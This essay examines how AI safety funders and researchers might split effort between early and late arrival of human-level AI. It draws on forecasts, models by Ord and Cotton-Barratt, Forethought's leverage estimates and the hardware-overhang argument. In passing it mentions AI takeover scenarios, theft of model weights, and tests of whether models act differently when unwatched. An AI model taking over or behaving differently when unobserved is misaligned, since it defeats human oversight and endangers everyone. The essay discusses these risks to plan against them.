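# Speed up or delay: research strategy when the arrival date of human-level AI is uncertain

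## What is the choice, and why does the arrival date matter?

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, such as writing software, running a laboratory or drafting a law. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Nobody knows when it will arrive. In late 2026 some of the people building it expected it within two or three years, while one panel of forecasters earlier that year gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2050.

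Until human-level AI arrives, governments, charities and AI companies have to choose between making AI safer, making it more capable, and delaying it. The best choice depends on the arrival date. A safety project that takes ten years to produce results may be very valuable if human-level AI is twenty years away, but almost worthless if it is two years away. The value of speeding AI up or slowing it down also depends on the date, though less obviously.

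Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, through better learning algorithms, training data or use of computing power. Safety research makes a catastrophe caused by AI less likely, for example by testing whether a model behaves the same way when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Many projects do some of both. Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and it could take decades or months. It would be fast if there were a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over improving AI software and each improvement speeds up the next, with no need for more chips.

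Transition risk is the one-off chance that the arrival of advanced AI ends in catastrophe. Background risk is the yearly chance of disaster from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, before advanced AI arrives. If background risk were 0.1% a year, for illustration, waiting from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028 would carry a risk of about 0.2%, and waiting until the end of 2050 about 2.4%. On the simplest accounting, waiting longer is worth it only if it lowers transition risk by more than it adds in background risk.

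### What a funder, a laboratory or a government can do

A funder can pay for safety research, including salaries, computing time and places for doctoral students. It can also pay for capabilities research. Some people argue that even a funder worried about catastrophe has reason to do this, because finding good algorithms early, before there is a large stock of computing power to run them, would make takeoff gentler. A laboratory can do either kind of research itself and publish the results or keep them secret. It can delay training its next system, or train the system and delay its release. A government can fund research, set rules about publication, and forbid or postpone training and release.

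People often confuse delaying training with delaying release, but the two have different effects. If a laboratory delays training, the more capable system does not exist yet, whereas if it delays release, the system exists but the public doesn't have it. Delaying release gives testers time to look for faults and keeps the system from customers who would misuse it. However, the laboratory can still use the system in-house to build the next one, and thieves can still steal it.

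In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect that if an American company soon trained a system able to replace its human researchers, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, says in a podcast interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), that he wants laboratories to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their weights and secrets. Otherwise a rival could take the system in the middle of a software intelligence explosion, and the laboratories could then face too much competitive pressure to slow down, even if they saw their models going wrong. Holding back a finished product would not remove this risk.

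A delay also needs a rule for how it ends. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that he prefers a moratorium to a pause. Development resumes by default after a pause, but under a moratorium somebody has to make a compelling case for restarting it.

### Why a single date misleads

An arrival-time distribution is the probability someone assigns to human-level AI arriving in each future year. People rarely write one down year by year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines large surveys in which each AI researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and combined the curves into one, and both steps took some judgement.

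Most published distributions have a similar shape, with an early peak and a long tail to the right. Ord works through one in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The distribution is from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is well known for expecting early arrival, and it predates his November 2026 revision. Kokotajlo's single likeliest year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median, the year by which he thought arrival as likely as not, was 2030. He gave an 80% chance of arrival between 2027 and some time after 2050. Ord complains that a minister who hears "four years" will take it to mean three to five.

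Planning around the median arrival date can be a mistake, even for someone who understands the median perfectly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that human-level AI arrives in 2028, 20% in 2038 and 40% in 2050, which makes the median 2038. A funder can afford one of three safety programmes. The table shows how much good each programme would do for each arrival date, in arbitrary units. All the numbers are invented.

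| Programme | Arrival in 2028 (40%) | Arrival in 2038 (20%) | Arrival in 2050 (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme on current models | 10 | 2 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Ten-year programme | 0 | 10 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Slow building of a research field | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5.0 |

The expected value is each payoff multiplied by its probability, added up along the row. The ten-year programme has the highest payoff of the three if human-level AI arrives in the median year, but the lowest expected value. A second forecaster who is certain of 2038 has the same median, but under that forecast the ten-year programme has the highest expected value, with 10 units against 5 and 2. So a funder cannot choose among the three using the median alone.

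### One budget, two arrival dates

Suppose a foundation has $30 million for safety research in December 2026, and suppose first that human-level AI will arrive 24 months later, at the end of 2028. A doctoral student who starts in autumn 2027 will only be in the second year of the degree by then. A book would also come too late, since Ord estimates that it takes about five years from planning one to its having a real effect. The money has to go to people who already know the field, for work on systems that already exist: tests of current models, tools that monitor AI agents, and protection against theft. The foundation can quite safely tailor this work to present conditions because, as Ord points out, a 2028 arrival would probably come under the same US president, with the same leading companies and much the same technology.

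If arrival comes at the end of 2050 instead, most of that work goes stale. Nine years before Ord wrote his essay, there were no large language models, and no transformers, the network design that underlies them. More than one change of that size could happen in twenty-four years. In this case the foundation does better to train people. At $300,000 each, it could put a hundred students through a doctorate, and they would have most of two decades left to work. Or it could help start a field. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance"; the field now has hundreds of practitioners. The foundation could even leave the money invested, and at a 5% yearly return it would grow to about $97 million by 2050.

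Each plan does badly if human-level AI arrives on the date the other plan assumes. In 2028 the training plan's hundred theses would be unfinished, and in 2050 the crash plan's tests would be for models that nobody has run in twenty years. Ord advises spreading effort across early and late bets.

The arrival date also changes the value of delay. Counting from 2026, a six-month delay adds a quarter to the time left before a 2028 arrival, but only about a fiftieth to the time left before 2050. A long wait also has a downside, because someone aged 60 in 2026 would be 84 in 2050 and might not live to benefit from advanced AI. How much that matters is partly a moral question. If we count everyone who might ever live, which is the impersonal view, the survival of future generations outweighs other concerns. Years of waiting matter far more on the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests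 of people who already exist.

### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has kept to roughly the same date since 2011, when he gave even odds of AGI by 2028 on his blog, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved In 5 Years*. More recently he gave the same odds for what he calls "minimal AGI", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years of October 2026, or about 2028 or 2029. Earlier that year Hassabis had said three to five years, Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

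Legg and Hassabis are predicting different things, though their forecasts sound close. In the interview that The Decoder covered, Legg described minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected "full AGI", which can do everything human minds can do, including inventing new scientific theories, three to six years later. Hassabis means AGI in this more demanding sense. He proposes to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity. Legg's date for anything like Hassabis's AGI is therefore in the early 2030s, later than Hassabis's own.

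The AI Futures Project expects faster progress. On 10 November 2026 all of its forecasters thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The biggest influence on their forecasts was a report from METR, an independent evaluator, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with most of the speed-up due to AI. Christiano puts the chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year at one in three. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down. That is the right starting assumption for someone deciding whether to slow down, but it makes the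 numbers a poor guide to when AI will actually arrive.

Other informed people expect a longer wait. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) and gave a median of 2040 for full automation. They disagree mainly about how likely a software intelligence explosion is. Kokotajlo thinks one is more likely than not within about three years, while Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to put the chance above 10–20%. Even Erdil's estimate is far too high to ignore in planning.

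Ord's distribution has the longest tail, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. His threshold is also high, since it requires AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that has at least doubled the pace of scientific progress. The 2050 median comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. LEAP's panellists answered in April and May, and Ord repeated his median in July, so neither forecast reflects METR's November report.

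The wording of a question can by itself move a forecast by decades. In the survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts documents, some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines could do so for every *occupation*. The two questions are nearly equivalent, but in 2023 respondents gave even odds of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

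### How good past forecasts have been

Early forecasts predicted human-level AI far too soon. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists Herbert Simon, who in 1965 expected machines to do any human work within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky, who in 1970 expected machines to reach average human intelligence in three to eight years. Later forecasts of narrower milestones did better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that the forecasts in a survey of 352 AI scientists looked "just right" overall six years later.

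Recent forecasts have mostly erred the other way, by underestimating progress. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. Company leaders expected it to be a little too fast, and what they predicted would take six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd reports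 that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Many of the misses on this list share a cause, so it is easy to read too much into them. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often chose a forecast between the faster and slower trends. The faster progress did last, and forecasts that relied on the slower trend all missed. Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%, though the median forecast for a hacking benchmark was 20 points too low. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, which is somewhat reassuring for people like Ord, whose threshold is a transformed world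 rather than a test score.

Progress has also been slower than some bold forecasts predicted. The best-known is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI automates its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

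Forecasters keep revising their estimates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months of new data. In August he gave at most a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, but by November he thought 2027 was the more likely year.

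## How should effort be divided between early and late arrival?

Serious forecasts of human-level AI range from 2027 to 2050 and beyond, so a sensible plan for safety research has to prepare for both early and late arrival. The value of preparing for a given date is its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if AI arrives on that date. Leverage usually differs between dates, so a 20% chance of arrival within five years doesn't mean that preparing for it should get 20% of the people and money.

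### When an hour of work does the most good

Toby Ord addressed this question in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He counted AI among existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its whole future. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so he was planning for a period of 25 years or more.

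Ord's main reason to delay work is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. He imagines someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She might then find that another part of the problem mattered more, that policy work would have done more good, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by working later, when she knew more.

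Other effects favour starting early. Course setting is more valuable the sooner it happens. A movement that is training specialists in a single risk when it needs generalists gains more from switching this year than in ten years. Self-improvement is also more useful early, which is why people take a degree at the start of a career. Growth means using labour or money now to have more of it later, by investing or recruiting. Ord thought that an early hour of movement building could very well produce a hundred hours later. Some research may also have serial depth, meaning that each step must wait for the one before it, as the tenth floor of a skyscraper must wait for the ninth. Ord was least sure of this effect, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

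He concluded that people worried about existential risk should spend the next decade mostly on setting course, improving their own abilities and growing, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or give the field academic standing. One reader wanted a broader exception, commenting that people who do interesting research attract researchers, while those who only talk about research attract others who like to talk about it.

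The value of this advice depends heavily on the arrival date. Even at 25% growth a year, an hour of recruiting takes about 21 years to grow into a hundred hours. An hour spent in December 2026 would have grown into only about an hour and a half by the end of 2028.

### Why scarce effort is worth more

Ord's essay mostly treats AI as decades away. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) asked what changes if AI might also come early. He counted arrival within 20 years as early and arrival in 20 to 70 years as late. Almost everyone agreed that a late arrival was much more likely, but many people would get the chance to prepare for it, while only those already around could prepare for an early one. If AI did come early, few people would have worked on safety by then, so each of them would have mattered more.

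How effort should be divided depends on how quickly the returns to extra work diminish. Cotton-Barratt examined this in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Suppose a problem will take between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years to solve, and nobody knows where in that range the answer lies. A natural assumption is that the answer is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step. Then 1,000 researcher-years give a one in three chance of success, and 10,000 give two in three. Each doubling of effort within the range adds about ten percentage points, whether from 200 to 400 researcher-years or from 20,000 to 40,000.

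If *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest plausible difficulties, the chance of success after *x* units of effort is ln(*x*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*). The slope is proportional to 1/*x*, so one more researcher-year raises the chance of success ten times as much when the total is 1,000 as when it is 10,000.

Here *x* is the total work that everyone will have done by the time AI arrives, including work still to come. An early researcher who solves easy problems leaves harder ones for those who come after her. Her net contribution is therefore one more unit of work on top of what everyone else will do, with no bonus for having taken the easy problems.

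Cotton-Barratt's first model follows in two steps. Write S for the problem of AI arriving soon and L for the problem of AI arriving later. The value of a little extra work on either is the probability of facing that problem, *p*, times the chance that the extra work solves it. By the 1/*x* rule, that chance is proportional to *n*/*r*, where *n* is how relevant today's work will prove to be and *r* is the total effort by the time of arrival. Dividing the value for S by the value for L gives:

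v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Ord's nearsightedness affects *n*, because people can see more clearly what would help with AI that arrives soon. L is in the numerator of the last ratio because an extra unit of effort adds less when other people are going to do more.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of each ratio from researchers at the institute. The median ratio of the probability of early arrival to that of late arrival was 0.22, which implies about an 18% chance that AI would arrive in the first 20 years if it arrived within 70. The median for relevance was 1.5, and the researchers expected about ten times as much total effort before a late arrival as before an early one. Multiplying these ratios gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3. By these estimates, an extra unit of work would do about three times as much good if aimed at early arrival, even though early arrival was less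 than a quarter as likely.

### When work attracts more work

The first model assumes that a researcher's work today has no effect on how much others do later, which Cotton-Barratt thought particularly questionable. His second model is at the opposite extreme. Work on each problem grows exponentially, and any work added today grows along with the rest.

Take a field that has done 1,000 researcher-years of work so far and will have done 50,000 by the time AI arrives. In the first model, ten extra researcher-years today bring the final total to 50,010. In the second, they make the field 1% bigger for good, and the final total is 50,500. Because success depends on the logarithm of the total, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the final total is 5,000 or 50,000. The arrival date therefore drops out of the value of an extra unit. What matters is how big a share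 of the existing work that unit makes up, which is 1/*h*, where *h* is the work already done:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The researchers' median estimate was that three times as much work had gone into late arrival as into early arrival. The value of work on early arrival relative to work on late arrival was therefore 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66, so work on late arrival was worth about 1.5 times as much.

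Both models assume that the longer AI takes to arrive, the more people join in and the less any one contribution counts. In the second model, today's contribution also multiplies over those years, which exactly offsets this crowding and removes the tenfold advantage of early work. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

The individual estimates varied a great deal.

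| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of arrival, soon to later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total effort by arrival, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work already done, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

In the first model, work on early arrival is worth about an eighth as much as work on late arrival if you use the lowest estimate in every row, and 153 times as much if you use the highest. Probably nobody at the institute held all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's might reverse the conclusion.

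The medians also hide how sensitive the result is to uncertainty about later effort and to how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt notes that the last ratio in the first model should use the average of 1/*r*, not the average of *r*. If effort before a late arrival is equally likely to be 2 or 18 times the early total, the average is 10 times, but the right figure to use is 3.6, because an extra unit is worth so much more in the uncrowded case. The result then falls from 3.3 to about 1.2. Cotton-Barratt also says that the logarithm, which makes the value of an extra unit fall as 1/*x*, does "quite a bit of work" here. If that value instead falls more gently, with the square root of total effort, the tenfold ratio shrinks to about 3.2 and the result to about 1.0, which means no preference between early and late arrival.

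He therefore concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one could easily beat a typical opportunity in the other. He thought work on late arrival was useful mainly for attracting more work, and that people should design it with that in mind. He also suspected that too few people were working on early arrival, partly because people hate looking silly, and someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will almost certainly seem to have wasted that time.

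### The sum with today's odds

In 2015, arrival within 20 years counted as soon. By that definition, even the LEAP panel's median of 2050, reported by Lee, now implies a chance of early arrival not far below one half, and Ord's median of 2038 implies a chance above one half. If the first ratio is 1 instead of 0.22 and nothing else changes, the first model gives 15 and the second gives 3, so both favour preparing for early arrival.

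However, a 20-year cut-off is no longer much use, because arrivals in 2028 and 2045 would both count as "soon" but call for very different work. Cotton-Barratt put the cut-off where he thought the best strategies diverged, and invited readers to move it. The table below uses an earlier cut-off. It is only an illustration, because the probabilities are real forecasts but the other inputs are rough guesses.

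| Odds | "Early" means | p(S)/p(L) | r(L)/r(S) | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 medians | Within 20 years | 0.22 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Ord, 20% | Within 5 years | 0.25 | 10 | 3.8 | 0.25 |
| AI Futures Project, 35% | Before 2028 | 0.54 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.54 |
| AI Futures Project, 65% | Before 2028 | 1.9 | 2 | 5.6 | 1.9 |

The AI Futures Project's percentages are the two ends of the November range from Lifland and colleagues. The relevance ratio is 1.5 in every row. The effort ratio comes from assuming that the safety field grows by 15% a year. Under Ord's odds, a typical late arrival might come 16 years after a typical early one, and total effort would grow about ninefold in that time. People who expect AI before 2028 mostly don't expect to wait decades if they're wrong, so their rows use a gap of five years, in which total effort doubles.

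For the 2026 rows, the second model assumes that past work was split evenly between early and late arrival. Early arrival was the neglected case in 2015, but that has probably changed. If twice as much work has gone into early arrival as into late, the last three results in the final column halve.

Early work is still more valuable in every row under the first model, but under the second it is more valuable only where early arrival is more likely than not. So the answer now depends less on forecasts than on whether a given piece of work leads to more work later. Recruiting and teaching clearly do. A test that finds a fault in one company's current model may not, though it could still be well worth doing. Todd's finding that most recent forecasts had underestimated progress is also some reason to choose odds towards the early end of the range.

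### What success is worth at each date

Cotton-Barratt's models assign the same value to averting a catastrophe in 2028 as in 2045. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill drop this assumption in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a rough research note from Forethought. They compare scenarios in which AI research is fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

People often say that the earliest date has the highest leverage because few others are preparing for it and the risk of AI taking over is greater, and Taylor and MacAskill accept both points. But a longer wait lets the safety community gather more money, people and understanding before the critical period. It also changes how well the future would go if a takeover were prevented. This matters because the good done by preventing a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future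 that follows. Humanity could avoid a takeover and still end up with a poor future if, for example, a few people seized control with AI's help or a war broke out.

Taylor and MacAskill each made rough estimates of four probabilities for each date and multiplied them: that no group of fewer than twenty people would end up controlling nearly everything, that no other catastrophe would happen, that enough people with good values would have power, and that those people would not go badly wrong in working out or bargaining for what they wanted. Taylor's results were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. (His four estimates for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, which leaves the order unchanged.) MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, so 2035 came out best for both. The 2027 results are lower mainly because a sudden takeoff makes it easier for a small group to grab power, and the 2045 results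 are lower because authoritarian countries, especially China, would probably have more influence by then.

On these estimates, a future without takeover is worth 1.29 or 1.54 times as much in the 2035 case as in the 2027 case. So someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start at once would achieve this larger reduction, but funders probably would not. If AI research is automated within two years, the field will be short of skilled people rather than money, and it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time. With a later and slower takeoff, a funder might have a long period in which to hire an almost unlimited number of AI systems as safety researchers.

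According to Forethought, work against AI takeover has the most leverage if human-level AI arrives in 2 to 10 years, with direct work best suited to the near end of that range and funding to the far end. Other work aims to make the future better if there is no takeover, for instance by preventing coups that use AI. For that work, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour focusing on arrival more than ten years away. They expect takeover to be less likely if AI comes late, which makes this work more likely to matter.

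They don't put much weight on the figures, and say that on another day they might have ranked 2027 first. A factor of 1.3 to 1.5 is also small compared with the spread in the Oxford researchers' estimates of total effort, which ran from 1.4 to 30. The extra term in the sum is a more lasting contribution than the figures. Leverage leaves out probability, so anyone choosing between the dates also has to consider how likely each one is. A funder who could cut risk equally in both cases, but who thought 2027 twice as likely as 2035, should still prepare for 2027.

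### How fast to spend

Even if a funder's leverage is highest for arrival around 2035, a model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) suggests starting to spend now rather than saving the money. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence over AI developers. Unspent money earns a return. Research and influence both add to preparedness, and the chance that AI goes well follows an S-shaped curve: extra preparedness helps little at first, then a lot, then little again.

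For a hard safety problem, the best plan was to spend about 35% of the money each year up to 2030 if the median arrival date was 2030, and about 5% a year if the median was 2050. Most cases fell in between, and all the recommended rates were higher than actual spending at the time, which Cook and Corlouer put at 3% a year or less. The best rate depends more on the arrival date when the problem is hard because of the S-shaped curve. A funder with time to save can do better by waiting until there is enough money to reach the steep part.

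Cook and Corlouer also considered the popular view that AI will probably come soon but nothing can be done in that case, so it is better to save for a late arrival. In their model, saving in this way was only occasionally the best plan. The chance of success had to be low but rise steeply after a few decades of preparation, the risk of losing everything in the meantime had to be small, and influence over AI developers had to either stay fairly cheap or matter little.

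They stress that these results depend on their own guesses about returns, growth and difficulty. The conclusions are still compatible with Forethought's, because a foundation can spend heavily today on people and organisations that will be most useful in 2035. It has to start now, since they take years to build.

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the same model to estimate how much it matters to get the odds right, comparing a forecast with a 2027 median to one with a 2039 median. If a funder who was nearly certain of the later forecast became convinced of the earlier one and changed plans to match, the chance of success rose by about 40% in relative terms. The opposite switch raised it by about 20%. But changing the weight on either forecast by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference. A funder who already gives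 substantial weight to both dates would therefore probably gain more from other work than from refining the odds.

### Dividing a field's effort

The results so far are about one extra unit of work. A whole field also has to decide how many of its researchers should prepare for each case, and the best split can differ greatly from the probabilities of early and late arrival.

Suppose there are 100 safety researchers, with a 20% chance that AI arrives in 5 years and an 80% chance that it arrives in 20. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, that the field stays the same size, and that work for one case is useless in the other. If AI arrives late, the field will have done 2,000 researcher-years of work, but only the first 500 can go towards early arrival. The best plan is to spend 400 of those 500 on early arrival, which means that 80 of the 100 researchers should work on it for the next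 five years, even though its probability is only 20%. The late case gets the other 100 researcher-years from that period and all 1,500 from the following 15 years. Its total of 1,600 is four times the early case's 400, which matches the probabilities.

Changing the assumptions changes the answer a good deal.

| Assumption | Researchers on early arrival for the first five years |
|---|---|
| Work for one case is useless in the other | 80 of 100 |
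| Half the value of early-arrival work carries over if AI comes late | 100 of 100 |
| A year spent on late arrival now is worth three spent after 2031 | 40 of 100 |
| A year spent on late arrival now is worth ten spent after 2031 | 26 of 100 |
| Half carries over, and a year now is worth three later | 48 of 100 |

A year of work now might be worth three years of work later because it trains people. However large this multiplier gets, the number of researchers working on early arrival never falls below 20, which is what dividing them in proportion to probability would give.

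Ord discusses the same choice less formally in *Broad Timelines*, his March 2026 essay for Forethought. He recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world will be least prepared. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do far too little of this. He worries that people who already work on AI safety have gone past hedging and are betting on an early date, though he isn't sure, because it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

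Ord counters that bet by pointing out that a slow project loses little value from the chance that AI arrives first. He estimates about a one in five chance that AI will transform the world within the five years a book needs, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. A person's best option is often several times better than the next best, so losing a fifth of its value often won't change the choice. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI. He doesn't put the figure higher partly because safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which makes immediate work more valuable.

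These figures depend on Ord's odds. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November range would discount the book's value by 35–65% for the chance that human-level AI arrives before 2028, and further for the chance that it arrives in the three or four years after that. With a 65% discount, the book would have to be about three times as valuable as a quick project to be worth starting.

Those who favour preparing for early arrival also reply to Ord that work for early arrival carries over better than work for late arrival. Much of the work for a 2028 arrival stays useful if AI comes later, because methods for monitoring AI agents can be improved, laws can be amended, and the researchers are still there with more experience. By contrast, teaching secondary-school pupils about AI safety, or backing a promising candidate for a state legislature in the hope of having an ally in Congress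 fifteen years later, achieves next to nothing by 2028. It is also easier to recover from expecting AI too soon than too late. A field that prepared for 2028 can change its plans if human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2030, but a field that prepared for 2045 has no time left if it arrives in 2028. In the simple case in the table, it is enough for half the work to carry over for the best split to put every researcher on early arrival.

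I'd be wrong to treat carry-over as free, though.

Some preparation for late arrival has to start now because its benefits compound. A research field that nobody starts in 2026 will be smaller in 2045 than it could have been, however many people join it in 2031. Work on today's systems may also become outdated. Cotton-Barratt and Ord both warn that if safety researchers become known for saying AI is imminent and it then doesn't arrive, people may stop listening to them, which would do the most harm if AI comes late.

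The distinction between quick and slow research may be changing. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 forum post, argues that people can start long research projects now and leave AI agents to finish them. A project that would take people fifteen years might then pay off even if human-level AI is close, provided someone has laid the groundwork and the agents can be trusted to continue it. One commenter on the post pointed out that this calls for somewhat different priorities from research that people expect to complete themselves.

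A field can prepare for both early and late arrival even if each of its members prepares for only one. Someone who already works on safety at a leading AI company can do a great deal in the next two years, and would lose much of that by leaving to start a doctorate. A nineteen-year-old student can do little before 2028 but might be running a research group by 2045. The two could agree on how likely each arrival date is and still be right to prepare for different ones. Forethought gives other examples of work that suits different dates. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI comes soon. Building up a community of safety researchers in China takes a long time and matters more if AI comes late, when China is more likely to be in the lead.

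## Would finding good algorithms early make the transition safer?

Dividing safety work between early and late arrival takes the arrival date as given, but capabilities research can bring human-level AI closer by finding better algorithms. In 2010 Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, argued that an earlier arrival could be safer, even though it leaves less time to prepare. They reasoned that if people find the right algorithms early, there will be fewer computers to run them on, so takeoff will be slower.

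The danger they had in mind is a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines this as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody develops the software. If the first human-level AI needs only a small part of the hardware that already exists, its makers can run thousands of copies within days, whereas if one copy fills the largest computer in the world, they have to wait for chip factories before they can run a second.

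### The 2010 argument

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, start from a case that Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and others had made for expecting human-level AI before 2060. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about the talk that he and Shulman gave on the paper, has a version with slightly later dates:

1. Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing, will make processors as powerful as a human brain cheap by about 2040.
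2. Within 30 years of that, people will use them to build human-level AI.
3. Human-level AI will set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems.

Sandberg thought the hardware forecast pretty plausible and an intelligence explosion moderately plausible, because people can copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and because humans did not evolve to do AI research. Critics usually dispute the step from cheap hardware to human-level AI, since someone with a fast computer still has to work out what to run on it.

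Shulman and Sandberg found that more hardware had clearly helped AI in chess, computer vision and text processing, but that better software often seemed to bring bigger improvements. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but AI had not improved as radically. They thought this was because progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that have to follow one another, so ten thousand people working for one year probably can't achieve more than a thousand people working for ten.

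Suppose first that hardware is the bottleneck, and people know roughly what to run but don't have a big enough machine. They will build human-level AI as soon as the best-funded project can afford it, and that project will have little computing power left to run more copies. Further growth then has to wait for more hardware, so takeoff begins at about the pace of Moore's law.

Now suppose that algorithms are the bottleneck. Hardware keeps improving for years after it is good enough for human-level AI, because people buy it for other purposes. When somebody finds the missing insight, there is enough hardware to run many copies of the AI almost immediately, or a much faster or larger version, so takeoff is sudden.

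So people optimistic about software should expect an early and gradual takeoff, and pessimists should expect a late and sudden one. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth takeoff. He considered a sudden takeoff dangerous because most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the AI docile, and whoever moved first would gain so much that they would be tempted to compromise on safety.

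### What a 20-year wait does

Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years and, with the right algorithm, one copy of a human-level AI would need a $1 billion computer today. The table shows what happens if somebody discovers the algorithm later and nothing else changes.

| Discovery comes after | Doublings | Copies that $1 billion can run | Price of hardware for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
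| 0 years | 0 | 1 | $1 billion |
| 4 years | 2 | 4 | $250 million |
| 10 years | 5 | 32 | $31 million |
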